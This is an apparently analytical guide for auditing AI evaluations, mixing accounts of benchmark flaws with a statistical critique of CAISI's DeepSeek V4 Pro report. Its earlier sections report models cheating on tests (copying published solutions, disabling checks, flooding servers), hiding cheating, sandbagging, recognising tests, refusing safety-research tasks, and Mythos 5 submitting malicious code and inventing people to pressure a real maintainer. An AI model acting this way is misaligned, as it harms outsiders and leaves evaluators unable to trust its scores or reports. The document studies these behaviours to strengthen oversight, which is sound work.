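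In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a platform to keep test data away from developers (NIST, 2026). Under its AI Technology Evaluation program, outside organizations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and NIST uses them to test models that developers submit. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

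The platform should reduce contamination, but participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can stay away. NIST plans to handle sensitive unclassified data but not classified data, which excludes some of the tests that matter most for weapons. An auditor should find out where each model runs. If NIST has to send its questions to a developer's servers, their secrecy depends on the developer not keeping them.

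*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that faults in tasks and grading can make a benchmark under- or overestimate an agent's performance by as much as 100 percent in relative terms. An agent that solves 20 tasks could get credit for 40. One benchmark, TAU-bench, counted empty responses as successes. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into software through known flaws, reduced the overestimate by 33 percent.

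Two easy checks would catch many of these faults. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a known correct solution should get full marks. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes a more aggressive version of the first check, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. When another AI model grades the answers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing that model's grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

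### Models that cheat

An agent with tools can sometimes exploit a fault that its testers overlooked. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described what CAISI found when it searched its old transcripts for cheating. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. Some models found the solution somewhere they weren't supposed to look. Others passed the automatic grading without doing the task.

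On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions online. This kind of cheating succeeded in at least 0.3 percent of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up later versions of the software in which someone had already fixed the fault, and o4-mini disabled a check instead of repairing the code that failed it. In at least 4.8 percent of transcripts from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, models crashed the target server by flooding it when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw.

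These rates are low, but the errors cluster. CAISI found that several models had discovered the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks. The benchmark has only 15 tasks, so a few flawed ones can distort a model's score far more than the average rate would. People checked every case CAISI reported, but the AI tool that searched the transcripts could have missed others, so all the rates are minimums.

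UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. An automated monitor reviewed transcripts from cyber tests and found that every model examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

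AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results. An outside auditor could test this review by slipping in transcripts with known cheating and counting how many the reviewers catch. AISI tested its monitor in a similar way, using examples that people had identified, and an auditor should request the miss rate from that test.

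The auditor also needs to know that the set of transcripts is complete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those, and a fourth incident among them, only while assembling files for an outside review by METR. All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, which told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online.

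### Refusals and hidden ability

Cheating raises a model's score, and refusals lower it if the evaluator counts them as failures. Refusals also spoil tests of how a model behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. But two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to take part, and a refused task doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged it. Evaluators should count refusals separately from failures and, when measuring ability, rerun the refused tasks on a version of the model without safeguards.

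Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary failure. AISI's researchers couldn't reliably pick out the underperforming models in the exercise described above. One useful check is to train the model on a few correct answers. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already, as the study of password-locked models found. An evaluator needs the model's weights or a training service from the developer to do this, so an auditor should find out what access the evaluator had.

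### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, staff ran seven models 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To measure the models' full ability, staff gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

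On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed every one. In 10 of the 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

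UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs its prompt wrongly led the model to believe that no solution existed within the rules, so failure in those runs is not evidence that the model couldn't solve the range. The prompt also didn't tell the models to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. But AISI found that the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

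The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. Any statistics that treated those runs as independent trials would be wrong.

AISI's researchers then tried to find out why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator producing the responses so that nothing could reach the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

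After about four edits had given it some of the new information, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. This suggests that an explicit rule might have prevented much of the trouble, though 3 in 25 is far too many for an evaluator to rely on instructions alone.

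Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One of its arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

To test whether the behavior was a one-off, the team built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model often reached its context limit (the most text it can handle) before a run ended.

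These rates are hard to interpret because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do in reality, so the test can overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave unusually well if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be being checked in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models, which rarely attacked, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rate to better training.

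Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is a useful check, and so is asking it afterwards what the test was for, but both rely on what the model says. While working, Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned that its conduct was being tested, but when asked afterwards, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's investigation. Anthropic counted 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having affected real people or organizations. Adding the single GPT-5.6 Sol run gives 10, which matches AISI's total. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts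 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, and because each had its own work to defend. AISI ran the test, and Anthropic built the model. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which will be a better check on both.

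### What a report has to state

Outsiders can check for most of these faults only if the evaluator reports how it ran the test. In January 2026, CAISI published voluntary draft guidance on this, NIST AI 800-2. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The international network's guidance takes three principles from the draft: make results comparable, test under conditions close to real use, and keep costs under control.

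STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is more specific about what to publish. It assesses how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it mainly for AI developers and expect much of it to apply to other fields, such as cybersecurity.

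The table lists what a report needs to state and scores CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on each item. The first eight rows condense STREAM's checklist. The last three cover faults described above that have no separate item in the checklist.

| What the report should state | Score | What CAISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, and what result would confirm it or rule it out | Not met | Fields such as cyber, but no threat or threshold |
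| The number and type of tasks, with an example | Partly met | A task count for one of nine benchmarks; no example |
| How the evaluator graded answers and checked the grader | Not met | No description of grading checks |
| The exact model and its active safeguards | Partly met | The model and its settings, but not its safeguards |
| Prompts, tools and computing budget | Met | A standard open-source agent, the developer's recommended settings and fixed budgets |
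| Results under other conditions, such as larger budgets | Not met | One budget per agent test |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty of each score | Partly met | Uncertainty for the combined score only |
| A human comparison, or a reason for having none | Partly met | Other models' scores, but no reason for omitting people |
| Which tasks developers could have seen | Met | Two benchmarks identified as held out |
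| Broken tasks, and how many transcripts staff searched for cheating | Not met | A check for setup errors, but nothing on cheating |
| Refusals and signs that the model recognized the test | Not met | Nothing |

The scores cover this report alone, and CAISI describes some of the benchmarks in an earlier one. The first row is a little harsh, since CAISI was comparing models' general abilities and did not claim to have found a specific danger. By the principles of AI 800-2, the report does well on comparability, because CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and budget on a given test. That works for ranking models, but a scaffold that helps one model may hold another back, so DeepSeek's results don't necessarily show the most it can do. The report's failure to mention cheating is harder to excuse, because five months earlier CAISI had advised other evaluators to check their transcripts for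 it.

Publishing everything in the table could sometimes help an attacker. STREAM proposes that the developer leave out the dangerous details, show them to an independent third party such as a state evaluator, and publish a statement from that party. When the state evaluator writes the report, another independent party has to review those details and provide the statement.

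## Checking the statistics of a published finding

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded that the Chinese model trailed the frontier by about eight months. A reader can redo much of the arithmetic behind this figure from the public web page. CAISI tested DeepSeek alongside three American models on nine benchmarks, combined each model's results into a single score, and looked for an older American model with a score like DeepSeek's. It chose GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

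### How CAISI got one score per model

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL). Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

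Under the 1PL model, an AI model with ability θ has a probability p of solving a task of difficulty δ, and its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). It therefore solves the task half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. The stronger AI model therefore has the same advantage in odds on every task, whatever the kind of task.

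CAISI reported abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 200 extra points multiply the odds of success by 3. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek 800 and the small GPT-5.4 mini 749. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds of success were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time. On one that DeepSeek solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58 percent of the time. The 12.5 is approximate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) equates 400 points with a factor of 10, which would make the same lead worth about 14 times the odds.

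The 1PL model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. More elaborate versions drop that assumption, and *Position* (2025) points out that they can give two models with the same accuracy different ability scores because the models failed on different questions. Some of CAISI's tests also fit the 1PL model badly. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, so its chance of success never falls to zero. PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, gives partial credit, but the 1PL model requires each answer to be either right or wrong. CAISI did not explain how it converted the PortBench results.

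The number of models matters too. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions using data from six common benchmarks. It found that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities were unevenly distributed. CAISI fitted its scores to 35 models, a small number by the standards of human exams, and did not name its estimation tool. An auditor could ask CAISI which tool it used, simulate 35 models with known abilities, and check how often the tool ranks them correctly.

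### The margins of error

CAISI reported a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points each for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between their scores is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. The lead is then between 420 and 500 points, or 10 to 16 times the odds. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a lead that large.

The order of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain. DeepSeek leads by 51 points, and mini's margin is 46, so the combined margin is √(28² + 46²), or about 54. The true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in mini's favor to 105 in DeepSeek's. This formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since both models attempted many of the same tasks and an error that affects both scores equally cancels out of the difference. CAISI could settle the question by publishing a margin for the difference.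 The comparison is also weaker because mini has no score for abstract reasoning, where CAISI had technical problems with the run.

The margin of error on a single benchmark is easy to check. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. The standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 285), or 2.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is about twice that, roughly 5 points. CAISI's July report gives the same standard error, so CAISI probably used this formula.

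Neither report gives a margin of error for DeepSeek's 32 percent on the same puzzles. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set. It did not state how many puzzles it ran or how it chose them. If it ran 60, the margin would be about 12 points rather than 5, even before allowing for errors in the estimation method. A random subset would be much better than, for example, the puzzles that finished first.

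SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, has 489 problems. By the same formula, DeepSeek's score of 73.6 percent should have a standard error of 2.0 points, but CAISI's July table gives 2.8, which fits about 250 problems. CAISI did not mention this discrepancy. Most likely, CAISI ran DeepSeek on only about half of the test. That would not bias the score if CAISI picked the problems at random, but readers should know about it.

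These margins cover only chance variation in which tasks a model faced and how it answered. They leave out the effect of CAISI's test setup, which can be larger. For the mathematics tests in its July report, CAISI used a prompt suggested by the developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The standard errors on those tests were mostly about 1 point.

### Repeated runs and related questions

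In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of a similar kind. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. CAISI's claim about DeepSeek is about general ability, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure.

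Running a model several times on each question narrows the margin of error more for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy. Suppose that, for the score of 71 percent on 285 hacking puzzles, three quarters of the variance comes from differences between puzzles and one quarter from the model's inconsistency on the same puzzle. Five runs per puzzle would then cut the margin for benchmark accuracy from 2.6 points to 1.2, but the margin for generalized accuracy only from 5.3 points to 4.7, because repeated runs don't reduce the variance between puzzles.

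Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of CAISI's mathematics tests, has only 30 problems. The July report gives DeepSeek 97.1 percent with a standard error of 1.2 points. Those numbers fit 204 correct answers in 210 attempts, or seven attempts at each problem, if every attempt is counted as independent. But attempts at the same problem form a cluster, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. The standard error for similar problems would be 2.9 points if all six wrong answers came from one problem, and 1.1 points if they came from six different problems. An auditor needs the results for each problem to tell which is right.

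Different tasks that share a source also form clusters. SWE-bench Verified takes its 489 problems from 12 software projects, and a model that knows one project well may do well on all of that project's problems. If every cluster has m tasks, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Each project supplies about 41 problems on average, so a correlation of 0.05 would triple the variance and multiply the margin of error by 1.7. An auditor can estimate ρ from task-level results.

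Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a type of regression that estimates the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together, much as item response theory does. When they tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging. It requires more assumptions, some of which an analyst can test. It also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. For example, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question were more consistent in the first set. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would miss this difference.

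### The gap on each benchmark

If GPT-5.5 has 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds on every task, we might expect a similar ratio on each benchmark. The published scores give much smaller ratios. The table shows the weight each benchmark would have if only these nine counted.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | 71% | 32% (estimated) | 5.2 |
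| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 97% | No finite value |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |

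None of the finite ratios is close to 12.5. Their geometric mean, using these weights and leaving out OTIS-AIME, is about 3, which corresponds to a lead of 200 points rather than 460.

This doesn't prove that CAISI made a mistake, because averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty shrinks an odds ratio. For example, suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. DeepSeek solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones, for an overall score of 46 percent. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, for an overall score of about 60 percent. The odds ratio calculated from the overall scores is only 1.7, because both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones. If DeepSeek had instead had a 46 percent chance of solving each task, GPT-5.5 would have scored 91 percent.

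Shrinkage could therefore explain the small ratios. Or GPT-5.5's advantage may be large in hacking and small in science, in which case a single number for both is misleading. An auditor can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, but could with task-level data. On any one task, the probability that only GPT-5.5 succeeds, divided by the probability that only DeepSeek succeeds, equals the ratio of their odds, and the difficulty cancels out again. So if the 1PL model is right, tasks that only GPT-5.5 solved should outnumber tasks that only DeepSeek solved by about 12.5 to 1 on every benchmark.

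GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 5 points on FrontierScience. If the 1PL model is right, then out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 should solve about five that DeepSeek misses, and DeepSeek should solve fewer than one that GPT-5.5 misses. But the same lead could arise if GPT-5.5 solved 15 questions that DeepSeek missed and DeepSeek solved 10 that GPT-5.5 missed. The ratio of the two counts would then be 1.5, and the 1PL model would be wrong about science. CAISI could publish these counts without revealing any questions.

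*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing item-level data. It also describes item factor analysis, which tests whether a benchmark's questions measure one ability or partly reflect something else, such as answer format. An auditor could apply this technique across CAISI's suite to test whether a single "capability" score makes sense.

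### The weights and the critics

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If we count only the nine listed benchmarks, the three on which DeepSeek did worst (the hacking puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench) carry half the weight. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, blame these benchmarks for the size of the gap. They object that CAISI extrapolated the hacking score, kept PortBench private and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

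Their arithmetic matches the table. The weighted average of the odds ratios is about 4.7 on the three disputed benchmarks and 1.8 on the rest (again without OTIS-AIME). But DeepSeek scored at least 90 percent on four of the other six, so those four had little room to show a gap. Almost any two strong models would look similar on a suite that left out the disputed three.

Weighting every benchmark equally, instead of every domain, lowers the overall average only from 3.0 to 2.6. The choice of benchmarks has a much larger effect.

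The true weights are also unclear, because CAISI did not name seven of the 16 benchmarks it used to fit the scores behind its chart of capability over time. Its July report names six older benchmarks used in a similar fit, including Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam. If the May fit included those six, the nominal share of the three disputed benchmarks would fall from a half to about a third. But an older benchmark that DeepSeek never took would affect DeepSeek's score only indirectly, by changing other models' scores and the estimated difficulty of the tasks. To work out the real weights, a reader needs to know which models took which tests.

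The objections to the individual benchmarks vary in strength. The extrapolated hacking score is a real weakness, since CAISI disclosed neither the size of the subset nor a margin of error. PortBench's secrecy would matter less if CAISI had published the detailed description it promised, but its July report still had only a short paragraph. CAISI's scoring of ARC-AGI-2 does not seem to have favored the American models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79 percent and Opus 4.6 63 percent, while the test's organizers gave them about 85 and 69.

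Brand and Lambert also argue that CAISI's scaffold was too simple, since developers train their models to work with particular coding tools. The simple scaffold probably lowered every model's scores, but we can't tell from this argument whether DeepSeek or GPT-5.5 lost more. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI's cost comparison is narrower than its headline suggests. CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. To choose a rival, it excluded every American model that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price filter removed the models against which DeepSeek would have looked cheapest. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models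 solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failures and are a poor guide to what a company would pay for a whole job.

### Eight months or four

The sharpest disagreement is about how many months the lag is. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Brand and Lambert read the same index as showing a gap of three to seven months since early 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an Artificial Analysis index on which the gap between the US and China stayed fairly constant, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

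Part of the disagreement comes from how each analyst converts a score into a date. New models come out at irregular intervals, so an open model's score usually falls between those of two older closed models. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The uncertainty range for its score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both older models. CAISI reasonably dated DeepSeek by the model it most resembled, GPT-5, but another analyst could get a much shorter lag from a similar score.

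An analyst can also fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applied both methods to a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with neighboring models and 2.9 months behind by trend lines. On Epoch AI's index, the figures were 4.4 to 5.3 months and 6.1 months. The estimated lag therefore ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months, depending on the index and how the lag was defined.

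Sampling error adds little to the uncertainty in CAISI's eight-month estimate. If the American frontier rose steadily from about 800 points in August 2025 to 1260 in April 2026, it gained about 54 points a month, so DeepSeek's 28-point margin of error corresponds to about two weeks. Anyone who sees only CAISI's margins of error will be far too confident in the estimate.

*How far behind are open models?* is the best independent support for CAISI. It uses 17 benchmarks and publishes its data and code. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds and measured the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The gap was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. That pattern would explain why CAISI, which gave half the weight in its table to private tests and hacking puzzles, found a longer lag than indices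 built mostly from public tests. The analysts warn that their private figure may be too high because some testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower scores, and because some "private" questions had passed through the closed developers' own servers.

CAISI's chart also led readers to conclude that the gap is growing, although the text of its report doesn't claim this. The chart has a straight trend line for each country's best models but doesn't show the uncertainty in either line. CAISI's July report added a shaded band that shows which straight lines are compatible with the data. An auditor should use that band to check any claim that the lines are moving apart. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) raises the more basic objection that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the open models have matched.

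### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

CAISI's earlier reports made simpler statistical claims. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in cyber and software engineering. It also reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek was usually cheaper, and listed this among its key findings even though it was less flattering to American companies. This is some evidence that CAISI does not publish only results that suit the government.

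In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that gave raw scores on eight benchmarks, with no combined score or margins of error. Raw scores are easier to check in one way, because they don't depend on a statistical model, but readers have to work out the margins themselves. On CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7 percent. That benchmark has only 15 tasks, so the 95 percent margin of error on Kimi's score, as an estimate of how it would do on similar tasks, is about 25 points. The difference between the two models could easily be due to which 15 tasks were in the test.

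The July report on GLM-5.2 placed that model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. That gap between Chinese and US models is two months shorter than the one in April, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because CAISI changed its suite. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek did badly, and added ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on software. To find out whether the gap shrank, CAISI would have to score the DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2 on the same suite.

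Later that month, the British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall and that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The odds ratio between those scores is about 6.7. Because the evaluators did not name the American models, readers can't check the average against anyone else's results. The average also doesn't show whether the weakest of those models was far ahead of Kimi K3.

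### What CAISI fixed in advance

The May report already contains two answers to its critics. CAISI stated that it had committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's self-reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model.

The GPQA result is good evidence that CAISI installed the model correctly, but it is weaker evidence about the disputed benchmarks. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, while the hacking puzzles and PortBench require a model to use tools over many steps, so a fault in the agent software would not show up on GPQA. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's own agent results would have been a more relevant check. Outsiders can try this too, because the weights are public.

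A fixed suite protects against choosing tests that make DeepSeek look bad, but CAISI's page doesn't link to a dated plan, so readers have to trust that CAISI fixed the suite in advance. The commitment also covers only the choice of benchmarks. CAISI still had to choose the weights, the statistical model, the subset of hacking puzzles, the scoring of ARC-AGI-2 and the definition of a lag. Making such choices after seeing the results can bias the answer, even unintentionally. Benchmarks can also be selected from the suite after it is fixed. One of CAISI's charts compares benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report with benchmarks from CAISI's suite, but the caption describes the second group as those on which DeepSeek lags.

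Pre-registration would deal with most of this. An evaluator writes down its benchmarks, weights, statistical model and main claim before testing, and deposits the plan with a date it can't alter, as the researchers did for the laboratory trial with novices. It may still depart from the plan, as CAISI might have had good reason to do when it dropped ARC-AGI-2, but it has to disclose and explain the change. Where several choices are defensible, the plan can commit the evaluator to reporting the result under each. For DeepSeek, CAISI could have reported one lag measured from the nearest older model and another from the trend lines, each with and without the private tests.

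These checks are possible even when a benchmark is secret. CAISI could publish the scoring rule for PortBench and a cryptographic hash of its files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. An inspector who later gets access to the files can confirm that CAISI used the tasks it had committed to.

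## Repeating the test in another laboratory

Anyone who checks CAISI's arithmetic on DeepSeek still relies on CAISI's data. A second laboratory can produce its own data, but the value of that data depends on how much of the original test the laboratory changes. Suppose an outside team wants to check the finding that Model K took control of 24 of 40 simulated networks. The team has four options, from weakest to strongest.

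The team can *recompute the score* from results the evaluator has released. If it also counts 24 successes, the evaluator added up correctly, but the team has learned nothing about the test itself. If it counts 22, someone made a mistake or left a step out of the write-up. This check takes minutes and catches errors. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the counts behind its percentages, but two of them don't match. It lists 39 out of 109 as 35.5 percent and 14 out of 109 as 14.4 percent. The percentages fit totals of 110 and 97, so these are probably misprints. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), which covers a 2025 exercise by nine state evaluators, contains a larger error. Seah, Zheng and colleagues found that an anonymous model, Model E, did worse at high temperatures (a setting that makes output more random), while Model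 F hardly changed. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the swap.

The team can *rerun the same code on the same model*. Agreement shows that the original result was not a fluke of one machine or one lucky set of runs, but any bug in the code would affect both laboratories. The 2025 exercise used Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle mention a file called "encrypt.txt" that is actually named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this error for 4 failures in 10 attempts. Any laboratory that ran the puzzle unchanged would see similar failures and could mistake them for a limit of the model. If the rerun disagrees with the original, the two laboratories may have used different versions of the model, different hosting companies, or copies stored at different numerical precision.

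The second laboratory can run the same tasks with another scaffold. If Model K again takes over about 24 networks, its success probably doesn't depend on the original team's software. If it takes over 33, the evaluator underestimated the model. If it takes over only 9, the new scaffold may simply be worse, and the original 24 successes still count.

Finally, the team can *test the claim with new tasks*. Agreement is then the best evidence, because a flaw in the original 40 networks can't affect networks that another team built. Disagreement is harder to interpret. If Model K takes over only 5 of 30 new networks, the new networks may be harder, or the original ones may have resembled its training data. The two teams can narrow this down by swapping tasks. The tasks explain the difference if Model K does badly on the new networks in both laboratories, and the setup explains it if Model K does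 badly on them in only one.

### What a second laboratory needs

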